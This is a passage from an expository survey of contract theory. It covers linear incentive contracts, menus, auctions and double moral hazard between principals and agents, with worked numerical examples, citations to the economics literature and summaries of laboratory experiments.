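The principal weakens the incentives of less able agents because strong ones would raise the rents of abler agents. The argument runs as follows.

1. An agent can produce whatever a slightly less able agent produces, with less effort. If the difference in ability is δ, he saves about δ·e, where e is the less able agent's effort. His payoff must therefore be at least δ·e higher, or he would imitate the other agent.
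2. The more effort she asks of agents with ability θ, the more she must leave to everyone abler. A fraction 1 − θ of agents are abler, so an effort of e costs her (1 − θ)·e in rents.
3. Subtracting these rents from the surplus gives the virtual surplus, θ + e − e²/2 − (1 − θ)·e.
4. It is largest at e = θ, and a share of s = θ induces that effort.
5. By step 1, an agent's payoff rises with ability at a rate equal to his effort. Starting from zero, it reaches θ²/2, and T = s² leaves him exactly that.

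If ability has a different distribution, (1 − F(θ))/f(θ) replaces 1 − θ in steps 2 and 3, where F(θ) is the fraction of agents less able than θ and f(θ) is the density. Step 1 holds for a contract of any shape, because an abler agent can always imitate a less able one. Noise doesn't prevent this, since he can match the less able agent's probability of each outcome as well as his average. So no contract earns the principal more than this menu.

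### Replacing a curve with its tangents

The principal could also post a single curved schedule. If there were no noise, she could pay y²/4 for an output of y. An agent of ability θ would then maximize (θ + e)²/4 − e²/2, so he would again choose e = θ, produce 2θ and receive θ². The tangent to the curve at that output is θ·y − θ², which is the contract he would pick from the menu.

Any convex schedule, meaning one that gets steeper as output rises, can be replaced by its tangents in this way. Every tangent lies on or below the curve, so no agent can do better with the menu than on the curve. Each agent can still reach his favourite point, because one of the lines touches the curve there. Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, introduced this result for a regulator who sees a firm's final cost but neither its inherent cost nor its effort to reduce it. If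 output is the cost saved, s is the share of any cost overrun that the firm bears, so s = 1 in a fixed-price contract and s = 0 in a cost-plus contract, which reimburses whatever the firm spends.

The lines do better than the curve when output is noisy. Noise with variance σ² would raise every agent's average pay by σ²/4 under the schedule y²/4, and under other curves it could also change their efforts. Under a straight line, noise changes neither average pay nor effort.

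### What the result requires

The schedule must be convex, so the agent's share has to rise with his ability. With quadratic costs, it does if (1 − F)/f never rises with θ, a version of the monotone hazard rate property. Many standard distributions satisfy this, but one with a long upper tail may not. Suppose a fraction 1/(1 + θ)⁴ of agents have ability above θ, so most are weak and a few are outstanding. Then (1 − F)/f is (1 + θ)/4, and the virtual surplus is largest at an effort of 0.75 − θ/4 (or zero once θ passes 3). At output y, the best schedule gives the agent 1 − y/3 of each further dollar, so it flattens as output rises. Its tangents lie above it, so if the principal offered them as linear contracts, abler agents would take the high shares meant for weaker ones. If she uses only linear contracts, she does best by giving everyone a share of two-thirds. Without noise, she then earns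 about 1 percent less than with the best schedule.

Outside options can break the result in the same way. *Menus of Linear Contracts in Procurement with Type-Dependent Reservation Utility* (Evans, 2010) considers firms that could sell elsewhere and would earn more there if their costs were lower, such as a drug company that could supply private patients instead of a public scheme. Laffont and Tirole's result survives if this outside profit meets a convexity bound, but not if it is concave. As in the example above, an agent's payoff rises with his ability at a rate equal to his share. Where the principal gives him only just enough to keep him, his payoff must equal his outside option, so if that option rises more and more slowly with ability, his share must fall.

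Both parties must also be risk-neutral. Evans notes that noise then does no harm, but that linearity generally fails if the agent is risk-averse. An exception is Holmström and Milgrom's model, in which the agent adjusts his effort as results come in. Packham's *Optimal contracts under competition when uncertainty from adverse selection and moral hazard* (2018) adds to this model two privately known levels of ability and lets abler agents have better outside offers. The best menu still consists of contracts linear in final output. If the outside offers are similar, the abler agent gets the same incentives as if the principal knew his type, and the less able agent gets weaker ones.

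Several economists, including Rogerson (1987) in *On the Optimality of Menus of Linear Contracts*, tried to generalize the result. According to Evans, this work showed that menus of linear contracts are not optimal in general, and Laffont and Tirole themselves later warned against treating linearity as a rule.

### Competition for the contract

*Competition for Agency Contracts* (McAfee and McMillan, 1987) studies several agents competing for one contract. When the parties are risk-neutral, the optimal contract is linear in a broad range of circumstances, and an abler agent gets a larger share and works closer to the first-best level. *Auctioning Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1987) reaches a similar result for firms bidding on a project whose cost the winner can then reduce. The winner's share depends on the cost it announced, and its fixed payment depends on both that cost and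 the second-best bid.

In the worked example, each bidder names the share he wants, and the highest bidder wins. The winner pays s², as before, plus half the square of the runner-up's share. If the bidders' abilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the winner keeps 80 percent of output and pays 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82. The extra charge doesn't depend on his own bid, so his best bid is still s = θ, and he gains from winning only if he is the abler bidder. Competition lowers his rent from 0.32 to 0.14. It raises the fixed transfer without changing the share for a given ability, although with more bidders the winner is likely to be abler and so to keep a larger share.

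A simpler auction sets the same share for every agent and lets them bid on the transfer. In the earlier *Bidding for Contracts*, McAfee and McMillan (1986) derive the best linear contract when the bidders may also be risk-averse. This contract is never cost-plus and sometimes fixed-price, but usually the contractor bears part of the cost. A lower share weakens the contractor's incentive but makes the bidding more competitive, because it reduces the ablest bidder's advantage. In the example, with risk-neutral bidders and no minimum bid, the best share is n/(n + 1) for n bidders, which is two-thirds with two bidders and 90 percent with nine.

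### How much a simpler offer loses

Most principals don't offer a continuous menu. In the worked example, the best single linear contract gives the agent 55 percent of output for a transfer of 0.20. The least able tenth of agents refuse it, and the principal earns 0.63, about 95 percent of what it would earn with the full menu.

She could also offer just two options: the agent either hands over all the output for nothing or buys the project for 1. The abler half buy, and she earns 0.625. She would earn 0.5 with no incentives, so these two options capture 75 percent of the gain from the full menu. Gottlieb and Moreira (2022), in *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard*, report the same figure from work by William Rogerson on procurement with uniformly distributed costs and quadratic disutility of effort, and 73 percent from work by Chu and Sappington on power distributions.

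In this example, incentives raise the average surplus from 0.5 to 0.83, and each party gets half of the increase. *Payoff implications of incentive contracting* (Garrett, 2021) proves that when a firm's inherent cost is uniformly distributed, a buyer who offers the optimal menu gets at least half of the efficiency gain, whatever the firm's disutility of effort. The example therefore gives the buyer the smallest share possible under a uniform distribution. Under other distributions, her guaranteed share can be more or less than half, and it tends to be larger when inherent costs are concentrated at low values.

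### When nobody can charge the agent

In the examples so far, the agent pays a transfer of s², which keeps weak agents from choosing high shares. If his pay can never be negative, the principal has to reward a weak agent for taking a low share instead of charging a strong one for a high share.

Gottlieb and Moreira show that offering every agent the same contract may be best when only the agent's effort is hidden and he also has private information. The parties are risk-neutral, and the agent's private information can concern his costs, his odds of success or both. The key condition, multiplicative separability, is that extra effort shifts the odds of the various outputs in the same proportions for every agent. All agents then agree on which contract rewards effort most. Suppose that success is worth 1 and failure nothing, and that the principal offers a choice between a bonus of 0.6 for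 success and a bonus of 0.3 with a wage of 0.1. An agent who succeeds a quarter of the time prefers the second contract, which pays him 0.175 on average instead of 0.15. If the principal withdraws that contract, she pays him less for the same work. He also works harder, which benefits her because she keeps 0.4 of each success.

With two possible outputs, the condition always holds, and any single contract can be written as a linear one. With more outputs, the best single contract is usually not linear. If higher output is always stronger evidence of effort and the principal's payoff is not allowed to fall as output rises, Gottlieb and Moreira find that the best single contract is debt, where the principal takes everything up to a fixed sum and the agent keeps the rest.

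Liu (2025), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection*, lets the agent choose any probability distribution over outputs. His disutility depends on the average effort the outputs require, and the abler of two types has lower disutility from the same average effort. The best contract pays in proportion to the effort each output requires, so pay is linear in output if that effort is. The principal's best choice is either one such contract for both types or a menu that discourages the less able agent from producing some high outputs or the abler one from producing some low outputs. If the required effort is convex in output, a single contract is best if and only if a principal who could observe the types would give the less able agent incentives no stronger than the abler one's.

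### Bounds on the loss

Other papers study how far a linear contract can fall short of the best alternative. In these papers the agent's pay is never negative and "linear" means a share of output with T = 0, the kind of contract that did badly in Bose and colleagues' calculations. *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2023) studies a risk-neutral agent who can take any of n productive actions. Each action requires a known number of units of effort, and only the agent knows his cost per unit.

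If the principal also knows his cost, a linear contract can do very badly. In one of their examples it earns her at most 2, whatever n is, while the best contract earns her almost n + 1. Uncertainty about his cost is not enough by itself to rule this out. His cost might lie anywhere in a wide range, but if the project is worth doing only for agents at the very bottom of that range, the principal is almost in the position of knowing it. A linear contract does better when a good part of the surplus comes from agents with higher costs. With a share s, an agent whose unit cost is c behaves like an agent with cost c/s who keeps everything. Let c_q be the cost that a fraction q of agents are below. At a share s, each of these agents produces at least as much as an agent with cost c_q/s would at the first-best. The principal keeps 1 − s of that. If agents with costs above c_q/s account for at least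 a fraction η of the total first-best surplus, her profit is at least

(1 − s)·η·q

of the first-best surplus. For example, suppose that half of all agents have costs below 1 and that agents with costs above 2 account for 40 percent of the surplus. A share of one half then guarantees her 10 percent.

That is a weak guarantee, but for particular distributions of the agent's cost Alon and colleagues prove better ones.

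| Distribution of the agent's unit cost | What the best linear contract earns |
|---|---|
| Density starts at zero cost and never rises | At least a quarter of the first-best surplus and half of the best possible profit |
| Normal, cut off at zero, standard deviation at least 1.77 times the mean | At least a third of the best possible profit |
| Uniform from zero, with the costliest agents not worth hiring | All of the best possible profit |
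| Any distribution | At least 1/n of the best possible profit |

The uniform case follows from the virtual surplus. When the agent's cost c is unknown, the principal replaces it with a virtual cost, which adds the rents she must leave to agents with lower costs. For a uniform distribution starting at zero, the virtual cost is 2c. An agent who keeps half the output acts as if his cost were 2c, so he chooses the action the principal wants. Alon and colleagues advise against reading the constants too literally, because the main point is that the guarantee doesn't shrink as the number of actions grows, provided the surplus doesn't come almost entirely from the agents with the lowest costs.

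They also show that the best contract may require a menu that grows with the number of actions, even if there are only two possible outputs. The principal can also earn less from a population of abler agents. For example, a bonus just large enough to persuade a high-cost agent to work moderately can be collected twice as often by an agent who finds all effort free. Because the agent's action is hidden, there may be no payments that implement the plan that maximizes the virtual surplus, though this problem doesn't arise in the worked example.

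The guarantee is weaker if agents differ in what their actions produce. In *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020) study K types of agent with the same costs but different odds of each outcome. The best linear contract earns a fraction of the first-best surplus on the order of 1/(n·log K), and no better general bound is possible. If the costs of the actions are evenly spaced, the guarantee improves to the order of 1/log(n·K).

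Even the best menu of contracts is subject to this bound, earning only a fraction of the order of 1/(n·log K) of the first-best surplus in the worst case. In other cases, it earns more than the best linear contract by a factor of the order of n·log K. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that just approximating the best menu's profit is intractable (NP-hard) with as few as five actions, whereas a computer can find the best linear contract quickly. Alon and colleagues note that if both costs and odds are private, the loss from a linear contract can grow in proportion to the number of types, even when the agent has only two actions.

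## Private information when both sides' efforts are hidden

An agent who picks a share s from the menu with T = s² reveals exactly how able he is, but the principal can't use this information because her work ends when she writes the menu. A franchisor who still has to advertise can use it. Advertising brings in more revenue when the franchisee is more able, so what she infers from his choice of contract changes how hard she works afterwards, and he knows this when he chooses.

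### Where the usual method stalls

Economists usually find the best contract of any shape in three steps.

1. The principal asks the agent for his type and offers a contract for each answer, arranged so that he does best by telling the truth. The revelation principle, a basic result about such offers, says that she loses nothing by limiting herself to them.
2. She subtracts the agent's information rents from the surplus, which leaves the virtual surplus.
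3. For each type separately, she picks the contract that maximizes the virtual surplus.

When the principal also works, the agent's report of his private information affects whether he gets the contract, what he pays and how hard the principal will work, and she cannot commit to her effort. Laffont and Tirole showed in 1988 that the ordinary revelation principle fails for a principal with limited commitment. Myerson had already extended the principle to hidden actions in 1982, in work that *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (2021) treats as a classic. He uses a trustworthy mediator, who collects the reports and passes on only what the parties need.

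In the second step, the agent's rent depends on the principal's effort. Her effort depends on her beliefs about him, which depend on which types would have ended up with the same contract. The third step is harder because she chooses one effort given all the types she considers possible, while each type chooses his own effort given the effort he expects from her. Under a linear contract the slopes are constant, and in suitable models the efforts have explicit formulas. Under an arbitrary schedule w(y), each type's incentive depends on which part of the schedule he expects to reach. That depends on her effort, which depends on the efforts of all the types. There may be several solutions, or none that can be written explicitly.

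In a footnote to *Optimal linear-payment auction design with aftermarket collaboration*, Wang, Wang and Xu (2026) write that the standard approach is "typically inapplicable" to nonlinear contracts when private information and two hidden efforts occur together. They therefore consider only linear contracts, for tractability, and don't prove that a linear contract is best.

Even a linear contract is no guarantee of a usable answer. Suppose that the project is worth θ·e_a·e_p, where θ is the agent's type, and that effort costs e²/2. The agent supplies e_a = s·θ·e_p. The principal supplies (1 − s) times the average of θ·e_a over the types she thinks possible, so

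e_p = s·(1 − s)·E[θ²]·e_p,

where E[θ²] is the average of θ² under her beliefs. Unless s·(1 − s)·E[θ²] happens to equal one, the only solution is that neither party works. If θ never exceeds 1, the product never exceeds a quarter, so no share gets the project started.

### An auction followed by joint work

Wang and colleagues choose a form of output that avoids this collapse. A seller auctions a project to several bidders, each of whom knows only his own ability θ, and then works on it with the winner. The seller is the principal and the winner is the agent. Both are risk-neutral, each pays e²/2 for an effort of e, and the project is worth

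(θ + supporting effort) × pivotal effort.

If the pivotal party does nothing, the project is worth nothing. Either party can be pivotal. When a biotechnology firm auctions the rights to a drug compound, the pharmaceutical company that wins is pivotal because it must get the drug approved, made and marketed, while the seller supplies supporting data. A university is pivotal when it licenses an algorithm that it must constantly refine.

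In the auction, a mediator takes the bidders' reports, picks a winner, sets the winner's share s and transfer T, and makes a public announcement that may reveal something about the winner's ability. The seller and the winner then choose their efforts at the same time. The seller has committed to the rules of the auction but not to her effort.

Suppose first that the winner is pivotal and that the announcement reveals his ability. The efforts follow from the usual conditions.

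1. Another unit of the winner's effort adds θ + e_p to the value, and he keeps a share s of that, so e_a = s·(θ + e_p).
2. Another unit of the seller's effort adds e_a, and she keeps 1 − s of it, so e_p = (1 − s)·e_a.
3. Solving the two equations gives e_a = s·θ/(1 − s + s²) and e_p = (1 − s)·e_a.

There is no first-best to compare this with, because each party's effort makes the other's more productive. If a contract could dictate the efforts, raising both by one unit would always add θ to the surplus, so no pair of efforts would maximize it.

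If the announcement left the seller unsure of the winner's ability θ, she would base her effort on the average θ. A winner she overrates would then get more support than his ability warrants, which would give every bidder a reason to appear more able than he is.

Wang and colleagues prove that the best mechanism with linear contracts always reveals the winner's ability. This raises the surplus because the seller can put more effort into projects with abler winners. For example, suppose the two sides split the value equally and the winner's ability is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. The seller's effort is then a third of the ability she expects. If she doesn't know the winner's ability, she supplies 0.25 and the surplus averages 0.367. Knowing it, she supplies 0.17 to the less able winner and 0.33 to the abler one, which raises the average surplus to 0.382.

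### The best share

An abler agent must again receive a rent. If his ability is higher by δ, the same effort is worth δ·e_a more, and he keeps a share s of that. His payoff must therefore rise with ability at the rate s·e_a. With abilities uniform between 0 and 1, the virtual surplus is the surplus less (1 − θ)·s·e_a:

[s − s²/2 − s²·(1 − s)²/2]·θ²/(1 − s + s²)² − (1 − θ)·s²·θ/(1 − s + s²).

For each θ, the best share maximizes this expression. At θ = 1 the second term vanishes and the first is largest at s = 0.68, so the most able winner keeps 68 percent of the value and the seller gets the rest. At θ = 0.5 the winner keeps 42 percent.

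The two hidden efforts and the private information affect these shares separately. If the seller could see θ, only the first term would matter. It contains θ only as the factor θ², so she would give every winner the same 68 percent. No winner gets more than that because the seller's effort is also hidden; when only the agent worked, the ablest agent kept everything. Private information lowers the share of everyone but the ablest, as it did in the one-sided menu.

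If the seller is pivotal instead, she supplies effort e_p = (1 − s)·θ/(1 − s + s²) and the winner supplies e_a = s·e_p. With uniformly distributed abilities, the best contracts in the two cases are as follows.

| Winner's ability θ | Winner pivotal: his share | His effort | Seller's effort | Seller pivotal: winner's share | His effort | Seller's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
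| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.87 |

When the seller is pivotal, a winner with ability θ of 0.5 or less keeps no share. Giving him a small share δ would raise the surplus by about δ·θ², because he would start to help. It would also cost about δ·θ·(1 − θ) in rents to abler bidders, which exceeds the gain whenever θ is below 0.5. When the winner is pivotal, the seller can't reduce his share to zero, because the winner would then do nothing and the project would be worth nothing.

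Such a winner earns nothing from the contract and signs only because Wang and colleagues assume that an indifferent bidder takes part. In effect, the seller runs the project herself and uses the winner's ability for free. In practice, she would have to pay him at least the value of his outside option, which their model sets to zero.

For other distributions of ability with the monotone hazard rate property, Wang and colleagues prove a similar pattern:

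- the seller's share falls as the winner's ability rises, except where she already takes everything;
- her share is at least as high when she is pivotal as when the winner is;
- the pivotal party always works harder than the other;
- each party works harder when pivotal than when supporting.

The seller always keeps at least half of the value when she is pivotal, but a pivotal winner can get less than half, such as the 17 percent in the table.

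When the efforts are substitutes, let the project be worth θ·(e_a + e_p), where θ is the winner's ability. If abilities are uniformly distributed, the best contract gives the winner a share of 1 − 1/(2θ) when θ is above 0.5 and nothing otherwise. The most able winner gets half, the same share that equal partners get without private information, and a winner of ability 0.75 gets a third.

### Why the seller earns more when she is pivotal

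The seller's expected revenue is higher when her own effort is pivotal than when the bidder's is, whatever the distribution of abilities. In the uniform example with a single bidder, she earns about 0.20 if her effort is pivotal and 0.17 if the bidder's is. With two bidders, the figures are about 0.31 and 0.27.

Wang and colleagues attribute the revenue gap in one place to lower rents rather than a higher surplus, and in another to both. In the single-bidder example both contribute, and lower rents account for about three-quarters of the gap. The winner's average rent is about 0.016 when the seller is pivotal and 0.041 when the winner is. It is lower when the seller is pivotal partly because half of all winners then have no share from which to earn a rent. The average surplus is 0.219 when the seller is pivotal and 0.210 when the winner is. The percentage gap narrows as more bidders compete,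 because the winner is then likely to have an ability close to 1, where the two cases yield the same revenue.

The comparison swaps only the roles and holds the distribution of ability and the costs of effort fixed. A real seller can rarely swap the roles, but Wang and colleagues also study a seller who can adjust how much the project depends on each party, for example through its design. They find that the setting with the highest upper bound on her revenue never makes the winner's effort the more critical of the two. If their conditions for reaching that bound hold, she would choose that setting.

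### Letting the bidders set the terms

When the winner is pivotal, the best mechanism can be run as an ascending auction. The price rises on a clock, and bidders who leave cannot return. After the last rival leaves, the remaining bidder can let the price rise further before stopping. The price at which he stops determines his share, and his transfer depends on both that price and the price at which the last rival left. Each bidder does best to leave when the price equals his virtual surplus, whatever the other bidders do.

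Suppose the two bidders have abilities of 0.75 and 0.5.

1. The weaker bidder leaves at a price of 0.07, his virtual surplus.
2. The other stays in until 0.29. He gets a share of 0.59, pays 0.113 and expects a profit of 0.056.
3. If he had stopped as soon as his rival left, he would have got a share of 0.42 for only 0.039. But the seller would have taken him for a bidder of ability 0.5 and supplied an effort of 0.16 instead of 0.24. He would have expected a profit of 0.035.

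The transfer equals the winner's expected payoff before the transfer, minus the rent that accumulates between the runner-up's ability and his own. More competition therefore raises the transfer but does not change the share for a given ability, as was the case when only the agent worked.

If the bidders' abilities come from different distributions, the ablest bidder doesn't always win. The project goes to the bidder with the highest virtual surplus, which includes a deduction for rents that depends on the bidder's distribution as well as ability.

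When the seller is pivotal, the auction only approximates the best outcome. Weaker bidders would get a share of zero and expect to earn nothing at any price, so they would have no reason to drop out at the right one. The seller has to give them a tiny share so that bidders drop out in the correct order.

### Whether a curved contract could do better

The proof for a known environment gives a partial answer. Suppose that luck affects output only through the project's value and that the mechanism always reveals the winner's ability. Let the winner's pay be any function of output, and let W′ be the rate at which his expected pay rises with the expected value, measured at the intended efforts. Three things follow when he is pivotal.

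1. His effort satisfies e_a = W′·(θ + e_p).
2. The seller's effort satisfies e_p = (1 − W′)·e_a.
3. His rent rises with ability at the rate W′·e_a.

These are the conditions for a linear contract, with W′ in place of s. The contract affects efforts and rents only through W′, so a linear contract with a share equal to W′ has the same virtual surplus. Wang and colleagues show that bidders report truthfully under the best linear contracts, so no nonlinear contract can earn the seller more if the winner's ability becomes public. The same reasoning applies when the seller is pivotal.

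The argument no longer holds if the mechanism keeps the winner's ability partly hidden. Two types can face different slopes under the same curved contract, though not under the same linear one, because they expect different outputs. The seller would lose some of the benefit of knowing whom she is working with, but might gain from the curve. Wang and colleagues prove only that full disclosure is best among linear contracts, so they leave open whether a curved contract with partial disclosure could do better.

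### Information that arrives after signing

The winner in the auction earns a rent because he knows his ability before he signs. In *Sharing revenue and control*, Hagiu and Wright let the agent learn his private information after signing. Both parties make a hidden investment and split the revenue through a share and a fixed transfer T. The agent also gets a benefit b from each dollar of revenue, as a cinema does when a popular film sells more popcorn, and only he ever observes b. Because he doesn't know b when he signs, the principal can set T equal to the agent's entire expected payoff, so his private information earns him no rent.

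If the agent already knew b, a higher T would drive away agents with low benefits. Hagiu and Wright note that even without that complication, linear contracts are not necessarily optimal in their model, since uncertainty might make a variable share better.

When the agent learns b late, the principal must find a way to use information she cannot see. Part of revenue depends on a task, such as local advertising, whose amount she can write into the contract. If she fixes the amount, the agent cannot use his knowledge of b. If she leaves it to him, he advertises more when b is high, but too little on average because he keeps only part of the revenue. She can also set a minimum and let him exceed it.

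In one of Hagiu and Wright's numerical cases, the agent's effort is twice as productive as the principal's, as in the earlier worked case, and local advertising is as productive as the agent's effort. The private benefit averages one dollar per dollar of revenue. If it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2 dollars, their formulas give these results.

| Clause on local advertising | Agent's share | Principal's expected profit |
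|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 0.60 | 11.07 |
| At least 1.35 | 0.65 | 11.18 |
| Left to the agent | 0.67 | 11.17 |

The agent's share is lower than the 0.8 of the worked case because his private benefit already gives him a reason to work. The share rises with his freedom, and Hagiu and Wright prove that this ordering holds in general.

Setting a minimum earns only about 1 percent more than fixing the amount and 0.1 percent more than giving the agent complete freedom, so if checking his advertising had even a small cost, it would be better to let him choose freely. The value of his discretion depends on how much he knows that she doesn't. If b varied by less than 0.4 on either side of its average, she would do best to fix the amount.

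*Controlling versus enabling* (Hagiu and Wright, 2017) studies a related problem in which nobody has private information in the main model and no contract can fix the amount of advertising, so the principal chooses only who controls it. If advertising costs both parties the same, control should go to whoever has the larger share of revenue. In the case above, without the private benefit, the agent should control the advertising and keep 83 percent, the share found earlier. The surplus is then 2.58, compared with 2.33 if the principal controls it and he keeps 67 percent. Linear contracts do as well as any others here, because again only the slope matters. Unlike in the case where the agent has private information, the principal never gives up control to use his knowledge.

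*Gaining control by losing control* considers an upstream task whose effort nobody can verify and a downstream task that only the agent can do, under conditions only he knows. If the principal does the upstream task herself, she works too hard rather than too little, which worsens the downstream distortion caused by his private information. She does best to keep the task if the effort is a light burden and to delegate it if the burden is heavy, even though he may shirk.

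When the agent also sets the price, the parties may need more than a linear contract. Hagiu and Wright (2019), in *The Optimality of Ad Valorem Contracts*, consider a principal who invests in a product and an agent who alone sees how strong demand is. When demand is strong, the agent changes his price, which changes the principal's reward for investing because she receives a share of revenue. She can therefore adjust her investment to demand without observing it. But sharing revenue also distorts the price, and correcting this distortion requires an extra contract term that varies nonlinearly with price or demand. With that term, a revenue share and a fixed fee, she earns as much as if she saw demand and set the price herself.

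### When the principal knows more

The party that offers the contract is often better informed. A franchisor has seen how its format sells in other towns, and an inventor may know better than any licensee what a patent is worth. The terms the informed party offers can then reveal what it knows. Gallini and Wright (1990), in *Technology Transfer under Asymmetric Information*, find that a licensor signals the value of her innovation by taking a royalty on output, and may leave part of the profit with the licensee. Explaining the innovation to him instead would make it easier to imitate.

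The worked case, where the best share is 0.8, can illustrate how a royalty works as a signal when both parties' efforts are hidden. The example now also includes sales that neither depend on the parties' efforts nor affect them, worth 1 in a strong market and 0 in a weak one. If the franchisee could see which market he was in, he would keep a share of 0.8 in both and pay a fixed fee of 2.24 in a strong market and 1.44 in a weak one. If only the franchisor knows, she would like to call every market strong and collect the extra 0.80.

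1. A franchisee who believes the market is strong will pay up to s² + 2s for a share s.
2. A franchisor with a weak market who made this offer would earn 0.5 + 5s − 2.5s². If she were honest she would earn 2.1.
3. She has no reason to copy the offer if s is 0.4 or less.
4. A franchisor with a strong market can therefore prove it by offering a share of 0.4 for a transfer of 0.96.

To signal that she expects high sales, the franchisor raises the royalty from 20 to 60 percent and cuts the fixed fee by more than half. The signal works because a royalty is worth more to a franchisor who expects high sales. She earns 2.7, compared with 3.1 if the franchisee could see the market. This loss comes from hidden effort, because the franchisee's 40 percent share gives the franchisee too little reason to work and the franchisor more than she needs.

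If more than half of all markets are strong, and franchisees know this, a franchisor with a strong market does better without signaling. She offers the usual share of 0.8 for a transfer based on the average market. A franchisor with a weak market would make the same offer, so franchisees couldn't tell from the share whether a market is strong.

Desai and Srinivasan (1995), in *Demand Signalling Under Unobservable Effort in Franchising*, study how a franchisor signals demand when she cannot observe the franchisee's effort. Signalling costs her more than when effort is observable, but she distorts the royalty and the fee less. A large royalty is an expensive signal because it leaves the franchisee less of the revenue and so less reason to work.

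The informed party can also be the licensee. In *The Licensing of Patents under Asymmetric Information*, Beggs (1992) lets a licensee who knows the patent's value make the offer, and finds that this is a reason to use royalties instead of fixed fees. An outsider therefore can't tell from a royalty which side had the better information.

These models also do not prove that the best signal is linear. *Informed-principal problem with moral hazard, risk neutrality, and no limited liability* (Wagner, Mylovanov and Tröger, 2015) studies an informed principal when only the agent works. In a large class of cases, signalling causes no distortion if the principal can offer sufficiently rich contracts. Some of the distortion in models with simple contracts may therefore come from restricting the contracts.

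A richer contract helps less in the franchise example, where both parties work. Suppose that luck is the same in both markets and that a franchisor with a strong market wants to prove it without giving up any of her 3.1. Expected output is 4.4, and she must receive 3.12 of it, which includes the 0.02 that her effort costs. If a franchisor with a weak market copied the contract and worked just as hard, expected output would be 3.4. To deter her, the contract must pay her no more than 2.12. Her pay would then fall by at least 1 when output fell by 1, so the franchisee's pay could not fall. He could therefore lower output by 1 by working less without losing any pay, and he would do so. As in the team argument, the contract can't use low output to punish both a franchisor who exaggerated and a franchisee who slacked.

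*Informed Principal, Moral Hazard, and Limited Liability* (2018) shows that, under limited liability, no equilibrium can give the first-best payoff when output reflects both the agent's effort and the principal's private information, even if only the agent works. In *Informed principal, moral hazard, and the value of a more informative technology*, Chade and Silvers describe equilibria in which a principal whose output is better evidence of the agent's effort earns less than one whose output is worse evidence. The agent can also be better off than if he knew the technology himself.

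## Laboratory experiments

Researchers who study a real franchise can't see how hard either party works or what the work costs. In a laboratory, they set the cost and productivity of effort, so they can compare participants' choices with a model's predictions. The participants, mostly students, act as principal or agent for real money. Effort is usually a number that a participant picks from a list, and higher numbers cost more. In most of these experiments, only the agent exerts effort.

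### A share or a promise

Karakostas, Sonntag and Zizzo (2015), in *Contract Choice*, put 144 students into pairs. The agent chose an effort e between 0 and 20, which earned the principal 150·e and cost him e + e². The greatest surplus, 2,580, came from an effort of 20. The principal could offer one of three contracts:

- a revenue-sharing contract, with a share of output and a fixed wage;
- a bonus contract, with a fixed wage and a bonus that she announced but didn't have to pay;
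- a trust contract, with a fixed wage and a request for effort.

The principal could pay the agent a fixed wage (a negative T) or no wage, but she could not charge him anything. The last unit of effort cost him 40 and brought in 150, so a self-interested agent would exert full effort for any share of at least 0.27. A self-interested principal should therefore have offered a share of 0.27 and no wage.

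In a one-shot game, 54 of the 72 principals chose revenue sharing, 15 the bonus contract and 3 the trust contract. Over six rounds with the same partner, the proportion choosing revenue sharing rose from 71 to 86 percent. Agents' effort averaged 16.2 under revenue sharing, 10.1 under the bonus contract and 4.9 under the trust contract. Principals did not pay the bonus they had announced more than four times out of five, so both sides had good reason not to rely on promises. Principals who had first tried all three contracts chose revenue sharing 81 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the others.

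People therefore understand a share and respond to it. The experiment also somewhat supports the claim that T doesn't affect effort, because a higher fixed wage did not change agents' effort under revenue sharing.

In *An experimental investigation of the 'tenuous trade-off' between risk and incentives in organizations*, Chowdhury and Karakostas (2020) had 360 participants use contracts with a fixed wage and a piece rate. There were three treatments: no luck, luck that affected only the agent's pay, and luck that affected both parties. Agents worked harder for a higher piece rate but also for a higher fixed wage, apparently to return a favour. Principals offered lower piece rates and higher fixed wages when pay was risky, as the theory says they should. For a participant with a typical dislike of risk, the best share falls from 0.4 without luck to about 0.27 with it.

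### Bargaining when effort is hidden

Hoppe and Schmitz (2018), in *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility*, paired 754 participants and let each pair negotiate its own contract. High effort cost the agent 4 and gave a five-in-six chance that output would be 26 rather than 14. Each party had an outside option of 5. The pairs bargained by exchanging offers, and their earnings lost 1 percent of their value each round.

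There were eight treatments, with about 47 pairs in each. They varied whether a contract could depend on effort, whether it could depend on output, and whether the parties could send each other messages. The table gives the percentage of pairs that ended up with high effort.

| What the contract could depend on | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Output and effort | 81 | 87 |
| Output only | 61 | 81 |
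| Effort only | 70 | 65 |
| Neither | 6 | 40 |

When pay could depend on output, most pairs overcame the problem of hidden effort. Pairs who could not exchange messages did so less often than pairs who could write effort into the contract, but with messages the difference was no longer statistically significant. Hoppe and Schmitz conclude that the loss came mainly from uncertainty about whether the other person had understood the incentives, which is left out of models that assume everyone calculates correctly.

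Every contract in the "output only" treatments was linear because there were only two possible outputs. Effort raised expected output by 10 and cost 4, so any share of at least 0.4 was enough to induce it. The parties could then divide the surplus of 20 equally with a share of 0.4 and a payment of 4.4 from the principal, a share of 1 and a payment of 10 from the agent, or anything in between. Pairs who reached high effort divided the surplus nearly equally. Without messages, expected payoffs were 10.8 for principals and 9.2 for agents. However, because the two sides had almost equal bargaining power, a theory without fairness concerns also predicts this division.

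### Fairness and even splits

Fairness is easier to detect when the principal makes all the offers, because a self-interested principal would then leave the agent no more than she had to. Keser and Willinger (2000), in *Principals' principles when agents' actions are hidden*, found that agents mostly chose the actions that maximized their own expected profit but that principals departed from the theory. Three rules described the principals' offers:

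1. The agent earns at least as much after a good outcome as after a bad one.
2. The agent must not risk a loss.
3. The agent's net profit should not exceed the principal's.

Under the third rule, an agent can get at most half the surplus, and a principal who follows all three rules can still keep well over half. The second rule makes principals act as if the agent had limited liability even when he could pay, which rules out many outright sales.

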